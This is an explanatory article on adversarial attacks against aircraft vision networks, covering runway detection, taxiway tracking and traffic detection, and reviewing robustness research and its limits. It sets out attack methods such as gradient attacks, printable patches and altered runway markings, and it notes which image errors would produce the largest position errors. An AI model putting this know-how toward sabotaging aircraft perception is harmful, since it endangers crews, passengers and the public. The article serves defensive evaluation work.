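# Adversarial examples and physical attacks on aircraft vision systems

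## Aircraft vision functions and how they can be misled

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. The standard example is a photograph with faint added noise that makes an image classifier mislabel a subject people still recognize. Aircraft and drones increasingly carry the same kind of model, a neural network, which has many adjustable numbers (parameters) fitted to example images during training. Where an aircraft uses such a network to find the runway, follow a taxiway line or spot other traffic, a misleading image can in principle lead to a wrong maneuver.

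### What the networks compute

Vision-based landing uses a forward camera image to estimate the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public dataset of synthetic approach images, describes three stages. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. A second stage takes the cropped image and locates keypoints, typically the four runway corners. The last stage, pose estimation, needs no machine learning. It computes the camera's position and attitude from the keypoints' locations in the image and their known locations on the ground. Airbus (2026) wants to use the result as an additional, independent position source, which could allow automatic landing at airports without advanced ground equipment.

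A small error in locating the runway in an image can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated position. The dataset covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. Its example scenario uses images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, in which a runway 45 m wide spans only about seven pixels at 6,000 m. If distance were estimated from that width alone, measuring it one pixel too wide would make the aircraft seem about 800 m closer to the runway than it is. Real pose estimation also uses the runway's length and all the corners, so the actual error would differ, but an attack can clearly do harm without making the runway disappear.

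Taxiway centerline tracking uses an image of the pavement ahead to estimate cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline, and heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. A steering controller then turns the aircraft to bring both errors toward zero.

An intruder-detection function locates other aircraft in images of the sky. Its output can alert a pilot or feed a detect-and-avoid function, which commands a maneuver to stay clear. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes one such product by the Zurich company Daedalean. The product looks for gliders, birds and parachutes, including traffic that does not broadcast its position, and can identify an object from a few pixels.

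Drones add target tracking, which locates a chosen object from frame to frame so the drone can follow it. They also use visual odometry, which estimates the drone's motion from successive camera images and matters most where satellite navigation fails.

### Deployment in late 2026

None of the three aircraft functions has a confirmed certificate, though traffic detection is closest. Daedalean's partner Avidyne, an avionics maker, applied for approval of the traffic detection system PilotEye in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. In June 2025, AIN (2025) still expected PilotEye and a helicopter version to be certified by the end of that year at design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of software rigor. AOPA later reported that PilotEye had completed two of four audits by the American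 and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, and that no safety-critical AI yet held a certificate for civil aviation. The defense company Destinus then bought Daedalean. Its announcement, Destinus (2026), calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate, so it is weak evidence of certification.

Landing guidance has reached experimental flight. *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) shows Daedalean's system being tested in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet. Daedalean also cites a 140-page FAA report from 2022 that came out of its joint research with the FAA on landing guidance. Airbus has worked on vision-based taxi, take-off and landing since 2018, but in June 2026 it described its landing application as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification".

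For taxiing, the most visible recent work is Optimate, a project of Airbus's innovation subsidiary UpNext. Its test bed was an electric truck with a replica A350 cockpit (Airbus, 2024). *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the three-year project ended after 500 hours on the tarmac. Airbus had planned to finish with an automated gate-to-gate mission on a real A350, but the hours of ground testing do not establish that this mission took place. The company is also testing radar and lidar (ranging by laser) for obstacle detection (Euronews, 2026), so a future system may well not depend on cameras alone.

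The rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes EASA as moving toward requirements for each domain while its general AI proposal was still in process. By contrast, target tracking and visual odometry are ordinary features of small commercial drones, most of which need no type certificate.

### The optimization problem

Write x for the image, f for the network, y for the correct output and L for a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. An attacker looks for the alteration δ that solves

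maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 means each value can change by at most 8. Other budgets limit the total change or the area the attacker may alter.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a changed image that alters the model's answer but not a human annotator's, while staying within a set distance of the original as the human perceives it. Nobody can measure this perceived distance directly, and ε is a crude substitute for it. The definition also assumes that the output is a class, such as "stop sign", but landing and taxiing networks output coordinates, distances and angles, which are slightly wrong on every image. Researchers therefore have to decide how large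 an error counts as a successful attack, and a reported success rate means little without that threshold.

How does an attacker find δ among millions of pixel values? The usual tool is the gradient, written ∇ₓL, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would raise it by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, the most that any change within the budget could achieve. Faint noise can work because a color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million values, and tiny changes that each raise the loss can add up to a large change in the output.

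Real networks are not linear, so one long step often overshoots. Projected gradient descent, the iterated form, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))).

The operator Π clips the result to stay within ε of the original image and within the valid pixel range. Attackers commonly start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the search several times. The iterated form usually finds larger errors than the single step, so researchers also use it to generate examples for adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them). It isn't guaranteed to find the worst alteration, so the error it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst case, and a failed search doesn't show that no successful attack exists within the budget.

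### What an attacker can change

The formulas above assume the attacker can change every pixel. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a digital attack that is usually infeasible in the real world. On an aircraft, the attacker would have to alter the data as it passes from the camera to the network.

An adversarial patch gives up invisibility in exchange for something a printer can produce. It is a visible pattern that covers one region of the scene, and its designer optimizes it to mislead a model. Sharma and colleagues write the attacked image as

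x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ,

where p is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the scene stays as it was. Inside it the attacker can choose any color, so the budget limits area and not contrast.

An attacker can alter markings that the network has good reason to use, for example by extending, breaking or doubling a painted line. These changes don't have to look strange, since worn paint and old repairs are common on real pavement. Projected light changes how a surface looks only while the lamp is on and leaves nothing behind, but it has to compete with daylight.

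Natural corruptions such as fog, glare, rain on the lens and motion blur can mislead a vision system without an attacker. They belong to the subject because a researcher can search for the worst of them. Instead of varying δ, the search varies a few physical quantities, such as the time of day and the density of fog, within the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The search can find only failures that occur within that domain, so its results depend on how the domain is defined. Bougacha and colleagues, for instance, limit their dataset to good weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot render night or bad weather. AOPA reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but that its performance degrades as visibility falls.

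*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists both malicious and natural threats to aircraft cameras: patches that hide aircraft, optical deception, glare, weather and blur. The experimental evidence behind such lists comes largely from outside aviation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tabulate dozens of physical attacks that use patches, stickers, clothing, light and sound against road signs, pedestrians, road vehicles and general image classifiers. None is listed as targeting a runway, a taxiway or an aircraft in flight.

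### Surviving distance, angle and light

Noise optimized for one stored image works because every pixel keeps exactly the value that the attacker chose. A physical object's pixel values change during the approach. Between 6,000 m and 280 m from the threshold, anything on the runway grows about twentyfold in the image. With the camera settings given earlier, one meter on the runway covers roughly a seventh of a pixel at 6,000 m and about three pixels at 280 m, so the lens and sensor blend any fine pattern into an average color for most of the approach. The angle also changes, and Bougacha and colleagues allow for up to 30 degrees of roll far from the runway and 10 degrees close to it. Sunlight, shadow and camera exposure shift the colors, and a printer cannot reproduce every color.

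Attackers respond by building this variation into the optimization. The method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern P that maximizes an average:

maximize E[log M(ŷ | A(P, x, l, t))] over P.

A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the pattern and places it at location l in a scene image x. M is the probability that the model gives the attacker's desired output ŷ, and E averages over random draws of x, l and t. In each round, the attacker draws a few scenes, locations and transformations, computes the gradient for every composite image, and changes the pattern in the direction that raises the probability of ŷ on average. Details that work from only one viewpoint cancel out over many rounds.

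However, a pattern optimized for its average effect across sampled conditions can still fail in some of them, and the designer has no reason to expect it to work under conditions that were not sampled. Sharma and colleagues describe several failures in turning digital patterns into physical objects. LaVAN, a small patch, was as effective as larger ones but lost its effect when rotated or moved. DPatch, an early patch against object detectors, contained values outside the range of real colors and so could not be printed. Later versions fixed this but had less effect on objects farther from the patch, and enlarging the patch strengthened the attack. Attempts to disguise patches have also mostly made them less effective.

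### Access, transfer and feedback

Both gradient formulas need the network's parameters. An attack that uses this knowledge is called white-box. A black-box attack has to rely on the model's outputs for trial inputs or on a substitute model. Using a substitute depends on transfer, the success of an attack on a model or in a setting other than the one it was optimized for. Attacks have long been known to transfer between image classifiers, but with limits that matter for aircraft. Sharma and colleagues report that patches made for classifiers usually fail against object detectors, because a detector evaluates many candidate regions and the patch has to affect all the relevant ones. Bougacha and colleagues have published their runway detectors, so anyone can run a white-box test on them. Whether the result applies to a manufacturer's confidential network depends on transfer. An attacker who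 obtained such a network would have a stable target, since Daedalean's networks stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input.

Whether the network's output steers the vehicle matters as much as access. In an open-loop test, the images are fixed in advance, so an error in one frame doesn't affect later images. In a closed loop, the output steers the vehicle and so changes the next image. Suppose an attack adds a constant 2 m to the estimated cross-track error. The controller drives the estimate to zero, and the aircraft settles 2 m to the other side of the line. If the added error instead flips between plus and minus 2 m from frame to frame, an open-loop test would give the attack the same score, but in a closed loop the steering and the aircraft's inertia would smooth most of the error away.

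### What each kind of test can show

Tests on stored images can show that a harmful alteration exists. They are inexpensive to run, cover thousands of images, and allow full white-box access, so they work well for refuting a claim of robustness. They do not establish whether a camera could record the altered image or how the aircraft would respond to it.

Simulation also shows how the aircraft responds to an attack. An experimenter can make the same simulated aircraft leave the same taxiway a thousand times while varying the attack, the weather and the starting position. The weak point is the rendering. Bougacha and colleagues found that identical coordinates land in slightly different places in different tools, and they had to discard many images because of missing markings or impossible terrain. They ended with about 110,000 images from five sources, although their plan implied about 150,000.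 An attack optimized in a single simulator may exploit a quirk in that simulator's textures that real runways don't have.

A physical test shows whether the effect survives being printed or projected and then captured through air, lens and sensor, but only at the distances and in the light tested. Such tests are few and expensive, and researchers have run them more often on cars and small drones than on passenger aircraft. A failed attack is hard to interpret because a different pattern might have worked.

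Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated budget changes the output beyond a stated limit. Only such a proof covers alterations that nobody has tried, including future attacks, but it does not extend beyond that budget. A proof for changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel, for example, does not cover a patch. Fog, worn paint and low sun are hard to define precisely enough for a proof.

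## Runway detection tested on stored images

Much of the public research on runway detection uses LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a set of forward-looking approach images that Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry first released in 2023. The landing examples above use its successor, LARD 2.0.

### What the LARD images contain

The original version of *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from a chosen camera position. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 real frames from landing videos, mostly filmed from the cockpit. The main task assumes clear daylight, no bad weather and a single runway fully in view.

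Synthetic images take little work to label. Someone enters the coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and the software uses the virtual camera's known position to project them into every image. The team had to mark the corners in the real frames by hand. The videos also came without the aircraft's position, so the real frames can be used to test whether a network finds the runway, but not to measure how many meters off the resulting position estimate would be.

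LARD 2.0 draws on three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). It covers 260 busy airports with close to 980 runways. Many of these airports have several runways. The original version left out this case, even though such airports handle about 80% of commercial air traffic. About half the airports are reserved for testing, so a detector can't score well by memorizing particular airports.

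Bougacha and colleagues score their detectors by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1. Average precision combines how many runways a detector finds with how many false detections it makes, counting a runway as found only if the overlap score exceeds a threshold. Their baseline detector's average precision was 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.812 at 0.75, and 0.697 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it found nearly all the runways but often placed the box imprecisely.

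The same experiment tested detection just outside the operational design domain, where at least one quantity, such as roll, exceeds its normal limit but stays within twice that limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found about 56% of these borderline runways. Adding borderline examples to the training data raised this to about 95%.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

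Bougacha and colleagues also trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five image sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on Bing Maps and ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite images over the terrain, transferred fairly well to each other but less well to the sources with three-dimensional scenery. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. A detector can evidently learn the look of a particular renderer, but this comparison is only between renderers, so it cannot show how any of the detectors would perform on a real runway.

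*YOLO-RWY* (2024) presents a runway detector for fixed-wing drones and provides the comparison between synthetic and real images that was missing for the original LARD. After training only on synthetic images, the detector had an average precision of 0.760 on synthetic test images, 0.611 on ordinary real frames and 0.413 on the real frames that LARD classes as edge cases. Further training on real images raised the edge-case score to 0.579.

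Image resolution, runway position and the small number of real frames may also contribute to this gap, along with appearance. Doubling the input size from 640 to 1,280 pixels raised the score on all real frames from 0.578 to 0.707, so higher resolution recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the synthetic score might have risen too. Ducoffe and colleagues also found that runways in the real frames sit toward the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were mounted. With only 103 real frames divided among several groups, a few difficult images can change a score noticeably.

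Manufacturers have far more real data. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) describes an Airbus detector trained on 6,730 real images from 230 approaches to 95 airports, by day and night and in varied weather. The dataset is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot run attacks on it.

### How an image error becomes a position error

Suppose a camera resolves 0.01 degrees per pixel. A runway 45 m wide, seen from 3 km, spans about 0.86 degrees, or 86 pixels. If the network places the runway's edges only 76 pixels apart, a range estimate based on width would be about 3,400 m, so a ten-pixel error makes the estimate about 400 m too long. On a typical three-degree approach path, the height estimate would also be about 20 m too high.

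For small angles, the range is

R ≈ W / (n · α),

where W is the runway's width, n its width in pixels and α the angle per pixel in radians. An error of one pixel therefore changes the range by about R²α / W. The error grows with the square of the distance:

| Distance to the runway | Width in the image | Range error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 43 pixels | about 140 m |
| 3,000 m | 86 pixels | about 35 m |
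| 1,000 m | 258 pixels | about 4 m |

This example camera is much sharper than the one in LARD 2.0, where the same runway spans about 13 pixels at 3 km and one pixel corresponds to roughly 225 m.

Detection scores can hide errors of this size. If the predicted box is 76 pixels wide instead of 86 but otherwise correct, its overlap with the true box is 0.88, which counts as a success at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.75. At an overlap of exactly 0.5, the box could be half the correct width, which would double the estimated range. In the three-stage design, the box only determines where the next stage crops the image, so a loose box does not directly affect the position estimate. But box scores alone cannot show how far an attack would have moved the aircraft's estimated position.

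The kind of image error matters as much as its size. Shifting all four corners sideways by ten pixels changes the runway's direction by 0.1 degrees, equivalent to a sideways displacement of about 5 m at 3 km. Shrinking the runway by ten pixels produces a position error of 400 m. An attacker who wants a large position error would therefore do better to alter the runway's apparent size and shape than its place in the image.

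Real pose estimation is harder to fool, because the solver fits all four corners at once. From 3 km on a three-degree path, a 3,000 m runway spans about 150 pixels from near end to far end in the example camera. If an attack narrows the runway without changing this length to match, the corners no longer fit any view of the real runway, and the misfit may reveal the error. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system that also estimates an uncertainty for each corner, so that less certain corners have less influence on the estimated position. A misplaced corner would still strongly affect the estimate if the network gave it a low uncertainty.

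*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) derives a limit on the position error that such a consistency check could miss, for a given number of faulty corners. The limit is proportional to the ordinary noise in the corner positions, so a network with noisier corners could allow a larger position error to go undetected. The analysis has not yet been validated on LARD images.

Another problem is that the near corners leave the camera's view close to the ground. On average, 3.4 of the four corners and 4.7 of the five runway lines were visible in the Airbus training images. Part of an edge can remain in view after its end has gone, so Fritsch and colleagues trained their detector to predict the lines as well as the corners. They measured accuracy in the image and did not test whether the lines improve the aircraft's estimated position.

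### Searching for the worst roll and contrast

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested the whole process of computing an aircraft's position from an image. They trained YOLOv8-Pose, a standard network that outputs a box and keypoints together, on LARD 2.0 to find the four runway corners. A geometric solver then computed the aircraft's position. If the network proposed several runways, the system kept the one with the highest confidence, provided that confidence was at least 0.25.

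Before any attack, the standard solver's median position error on 1,000 images was about 70 m with the correct corners and about 201 m with the network's corners. The larger error is roughly what a one-pixel error in runway width would cause at 3 km in a LARD 2.0 image.

For the attack, the researchers took 100 random images and searched for the camera roll, and later the combination of roll and contrast, that produced the largest position error. Rolling the camera does not change its correct position. They compared three search methods.

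The gradient method was a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It changed the roll angle and contrast, rather than individual pixels, in the direction that increased the position error. Ordinary solvers do not provide the gradient this requires, so the researchers used a solver that does. Random search, the baseline, tried values from the permitted range.

GeoRobust, the global method, needs no gradient. It tests the middle of the permitted range, divides the range into smaller pieces and tests the middle of each piece. It keeps dividing the pieces that could still contain the worst case, either because the error at their middle is large or because they are wide and largely unexplored. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the error cannot change faster than some finite rate as the roll or contrast changes, but the user doesn't need to know that rate.

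GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit, from 2 to 30 degrees. The gradient method did no better than random search when only roll varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. With roll limited to 10 degrees and the contrast factor between 0.7 and 1.4, the median error the gradient method found leveled off at around 500 m, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 m within two seconds of computing per image. Under the most extreme limits, 30 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5, GeoRobust caused failures on nearly every image.

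The researchers attribute the weak gradient results to a position error that rises and falls many times as the camera rolls. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak, but a random search can cover the whole range with little computation when only one or two quantities vary. A manufacturer who tested roll with gradients alone could therefore conclude that a system was much more robust than it is. Random search is impractical for the millions of pixel values in a noise attack, where gradients are still needed.

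On images taken from less than about 2,600 m, GeoRobust made more than 90% of the estimates fail when allowed roughly 15 degrees of roll. Farther out, it needed about 30 degrees. The training data may explain much of this difference, since LARD 2.0 allows 10 degrees of roll within 2,500 m of the runway, 15 degrees from there to 4,500 m, and 30 degrees beyond that. The network may have failed at angles that were rare in its training data at that distance.

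Failures at small roll angles are more relevant to a normal landing than failures at 15 degrees. Theau and Ducoffe associate up to 5 degrees of roll with ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, which they say the system must withstand, and 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence and tight maneuvers. A 15-degree roll close to the runway is outside the domain for which the dataset was designed. The stored images already contain some roll, so adding 15 degrees could bring the total to 25.

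The definition of failure is more questionable. The researchers set the limit at a position error of 1,000 m, which is very loose for a landing aid. At 2,600 m from the runway, an estimate could be wrong by more than a third of the distance and still pass. The limit also treats errors in all directions alike, although being 100 m too far back along the approach is very different from being 100 m to one side of a runway 45 m wide. An image that "survives" this test may still give a position that no aircraft could safely use. The survival rates, which a stricter limit could only lower, are therefore a poor measure of how often the estimates were good enough to land with.

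The scoring also counts missed detections and wrong positions together. If the network misses the runway or returns fewer than four corners, the solver cannot compute a position, and the researchers record an error of 5,000 m, which always counts as a failure. But a system that loses the runway can report that it has no position, so the crew or another sensor can take over, whereas a confident position 1,000 m off gives no such warning. Close to the runway, a width-based range estimate would be 1,000 m off only if the runway's apparent size were badly wrong, so many of the failures there may have been missed detections. Separate counts would settle this and be more useful to a safety assessor than the combined rate.

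Missed detections also weaken the theoretical guarantee. The recorded error jumps to 5,000 m when the detector loses the runway, which breaks the assumption that the error changes at a limited rate. A jump can also occur when the system switches from one candidate runway to another. Theau and Ducoffe acknowledge these discontinuities and report that GeoRobust narrowed the region that might contain the worst case by more than 80% within ten rounds. That makes it a good way to find failures and decide where to look more closely, but it does not prove that the remaining angles are safe.

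All of these tests used single images. A real landing system would compare successive estimates, so it should easily reject a sudden jump of a kilometer. A gradual error that persists over many frames would be harder to catch. The researchers list video sequences as future work.

### Patches and altered markings

No published study appears to have tested an adversarial patch or deliberately altered markings against a runway detector, either inserted digitally into stored images or in physical trials on a real runway. Theau and Ducoffe left patches out on purpose, because a local pattern does not represent camera motion. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) uses attacks to train a more resistant runway model.

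Digitally inserting an adversarial pattern into runway images would be a fairly easy experiment. LARD 2.0 comes with published detectors, and its synthetic images have known camera positions, so a researcher could show the same pattern on the ground in correct perspective from many distances. Even a positive result would not show whether a real camera could resolve the pattern on approach. Testing that would require access to a runway and repeated flights toward it.

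The closest physical work, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo, 2026), studied how well patches optimized on a computer work in the physical world when the targets are vehicles seen from the air. It found that adding simulated weather during optimization did not necessarily improve the patches. This is weak evidence about runways because a runway is not a small object like a vehicle but a long surface with several standard markings, which an approaching aircraft sees at a shallow angle.

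Every LARD runway has the "piano", the row of stripes at the threshold, and Bougacha and colleagues discarded images in which markings were badly degraded or missing. That was a sensible way to keep the labels accurate, but it removed the images most similar to an attack on the markings. A detector trained on the remaining images may depend heavily on the piano, and its test score would not show this.

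Runway markings also change without an attacker. Bougacha and colleagues found that the public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few meters, and sometimes by more where maintenance crews had renewed the paint. Pose estimation relies on the painted corners being where the database lists them. If repainting moves all of them by 5 m, the estimated position will be off by 5 m, even if the network locates every corner perfectly.

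### Fog, rain, glare and night

Bad conditions can appear to have little effect on average. *Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection* (2025) presents a network that marks runway pixels and finds the runway's edge lines. Its overlap score for the runway area was 0.971 overall, and between 0.951 and 0.966 across different airports and in difficult conditions, including night, smog and mountainous terrain.

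An average this high can hide serious failures. A fall from 0.97 to 0.95 might mean that every image became slightly worse, or that the network missed the runway completely in one image out of fifty. Errors at the runway's edges also have little effect on the area score, because most runway pixels lie well inside them. The same network's overlap score for the edge lines, which matter more for estimating position, was only 0.626 overall. Thin lines are harder to match than large areas, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the area score is not a substitute for measuring position accuracy.

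*YOLO-RWY* reports a much larger loss on its edge cases, which come from the real LARD frames that Bougacha and colleagues associate with difficult weather and lighting. Average precision on them was about a third lower than on ordinary real frames. Precision improved after further training on real images, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions rather than from runways too obscured to detect. Because the group combines several conditions, its score does not separate the effect of fog from that of glare or darkness.

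Another approach tries to remove the effects of weather from the image before looking for the runway. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024) combines this with a correction for the tilted view in a crosswind, and tests it on AIRLAD, a set of simulated landings in degraded weather. The method can restore contrast that haze has reduced, but if fog completely hides a corner of the runway, the corner's position in the restored image is only a guess.

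All of these figures are averages over the conditions that researchers happened to collect or simulate. Worst-case results for runway detectors cover much simpler changes. For example, Theau and Ducoffe searched over a single contrast factor for the whole image, which imitates glare poorly because glare can wash out one part of the runway and leave the rest clear. They describe LARD 2.0 as varied in weather, but Bougacha and colleagues restricted it to good conditions, so the search did not start from foggy or rainy scenes either.

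Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, calculated worst-case limits for brightness, contrast and random noise. Their method passes a range of possible pixel values through the network to get a range for each side of the predicted box, then finds the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges could have. They required an overlap of at least 0.5. Because the calculation covers every image within the stated range, it cannot miss a failure, but it can underestimate the overlap, since some of the boxes it allows for may never occur.

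The calculation was practical only on a small scale. The test used a small network and 40 clear-weather images of one airport, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest brightness change was 0.02, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image, which is far smaller than real changes in daylight. On the same scale, the largest noise change was about half a step.

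No comparable worst-case search over fog density, rain or the position of the sun appears to have been published for a runway detector. Researchers could run one in X-Plane or Flight Simulator, which let them control weather and lighting. Bougacha and colleagues plan to use these simulators to vary clouds, illumination and season systematically.

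## Detection of other aircraft tested on images and simulated encounters

Another aircraft can appear anywhere in view and may cover only a few pixels when an avoidance maneuver has to begin, whereas a runway has a surveyed position and fills more of the image during the approach.

### From camera frame to avoidance command

*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that small drones can use to detect and track other aircraft. The first step aligns each frame with the previous one to cancel the camera's motion, so that a moving aircraft stands out from the background. A neural network takes both frames and outputs likely aircraft centers, each with a box size, a distance and the shift since the previous frame. Another network repeats the detection on crops around the four strongest candidates, and a classifier then discards candidates that don't look like aircraft.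 The tracker uses the predicted shifts to link detections across frames, and the growth of the box to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. In a complete detect-and-avoid system, a controller turns this track into a command such as a climb or a turn.

The training data came from Amazon's public collection of 3.3 million labeled images from real flights. Each labeled aircraft covers between 4 and 1,000 of an image's roughly five million pixels. AirTrack's recall, the share of aircraft it found in individual frames, was only 46%, compared with 33% for YOLOv5, a general-purpose detector. Yet AirTrack detected 96% of encounters, which required tracking the intruder continuously for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (610 m). Because a detector can miss an aircraft in more than half of the frames and still detect the encounter, an attack that hides the aircraft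 in only some frames may have no effect.

If the system never tracks the intruder, the controller takes no action, and a late track can be just as dangerous. AirTrack had at least a 95% probability of tracking intruders out to 700 m, a distance that two light aircraft approaching head-on at 65 m/s each would close in just over five seconds. The tracking range needed depends on the aircraft that has to maneuver. Under the drone standard that Ghosh and colleagues applied, a drone cruising at 60 knots needs about 700 m if it can turn at 32 degrees per second, but about 960 m if it can turn at only 11 degrees per second.

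A false detection can trigger an unnecessary maneuver. AirTrack's final classifier reduced false detections from about 11 per thousand images to about 2, but slightly lowered recall. At ten images per second, that leaves roughly one false detection a minute. Requiring a track to last longer before the controller reacts would remove more false detections, but it would also delay the response to real aircraft.

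### Image scores and simulated near-collisions

Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, tested the same detectors on single images and in closed-loop simulated encounters. Their dataset has 72,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, divided equally among six cloud types, four regions of the United States and three types of intruder aircraft. They trained a baseline YOLOv8 detector on 64,800 of these and kept the rest for testing. They trained a second detector on only 6,944 images, all taken around Palo Alto in good conditions.

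For the closed-loop test, they simulated 8,640 encounters, each of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft had maneuvered. They defined this as a simultaneous separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When the detector found the intruder, the simulator gave its position to a controller, which could command a climb or a descent. The baseline detector's results were:

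| Condition | Average precision on images | Encounters ending in a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 14.3% |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 15.8% |
| Stratus cloud | 0.783 | 14.2% |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 14.4% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 14.0% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% |

Stratus cloud produced the lowest average precision of any weather, but fewer near-collisions than a clear sky. The Boeing was by far the easiest aircraft to detect, yet it was involved in slightly more near-collisions than the King Air. Both results could be due to chance. With 1,440 encounters for each cloud type, a rate near 15% has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so the gap between clear sky and stratus is barely larger than the uncertainty. Across all conditions and both detectors, higher average precision was associated with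 fewer near-collisions. But large differences in average precision corresponded to small differences in risk, so a drop in average precision under attack would be a poor measure of the added risk.

Distance explains part of this. Average precision was 0.979 for intruders within 150 m, 0.942 between 150 and 500 m, and 0.714 beyond that. In a head-on encounter at the simulated speeds, an intruder at 500 m is less than four seconds away. An aircraft climbing at 8 m/s needs nearly four seconds to gain 100 feet, plus the time it takes to start climbing. Detection beyond 500 m therefore matters most, but more than 60% of the images show closer intruders, which raises the overall score.

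Recall can also be a misleading measure of safety. The detector trained only on good conditions missed slightly fewer aircraft than the baseline, with a recall of 0.928 against 0.907, but its precision was much lower. In the simulator, 16.5% of its encounters ended in a near-collision, compared with 14.3% for the baseline. With 8,640 encounters, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The simulator leaves out some ways an attack could cause harm. Because the controller receives the intruder's position from the simulator, an attack that made the intruder look farther away would have no effect. Each encounter also involves only two aircraft, so a needless climb cannot create a conflict with a third.

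### Weighting errors by collision risk

Missing an intruder matters most when there is just enough time left to get clear. A miss one second before a collision changes little because no maneuver can prevent the collision by then, and a single miss 40 seconds ahead matters little because later frames offer more chances to detect the intruder.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, turned this into a calculation. Let s be the state of the encounter, which includes the relative altitude, the vertical rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Let ε be the perception error, which is 1 if the detector misses the intruder and 0 if it finds it. The risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected future cost of making that error in that state, and the cost is higher the smaller the vertical separation when the aircraft pass. The researchers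 computed it by working backward from that moment, assuming that the detector would miss intruders in later frames as often as their baseline did. A more cautious version averages only the worst outcomes. The importance of a correct detection is then

w(s) = ρ(s, 1) − ρ(s, 0).

They added the risk function to the training loss, so that low confidence in a real intruder was penalized more heavily where a miss would be dangerous. They also used it to generate more training images from states with a high w(s).

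They then tested the detectors on 1,000 simulated encounters, with three training runs for each method. Changing the loss alone made a slight difference, but the risk-weighted training images reduced near mid-air collisions by 33%, and both methods together reduced them by 37%. This improvement did not show up on a separate set of images with intruders spread evenly across the camera's view, where recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, which is within the variation between runs. Precision was also nearly unchanged, so the detector had not simply become more likely to report an aircraft.

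Some of the 37% gain may come from a closer match between the training images and the test encounters, rather than from risk weighting. The baseline detector was trained on images of intruders placed uniformly in the camera's view, while the risk-weighted images used the same ranges of speed and relative heading as the test encounters. Training a detector on encounter images without risk weighting would separate the two effects.

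The same calculation suggests that attacks would be better scored by weighting each missed detection by w(s) than by averaging over all images. An attack that hides the intruder in 5% of frames could be harmless or fatal, depending on which frames they are, and an average would not distinguish the two cases.

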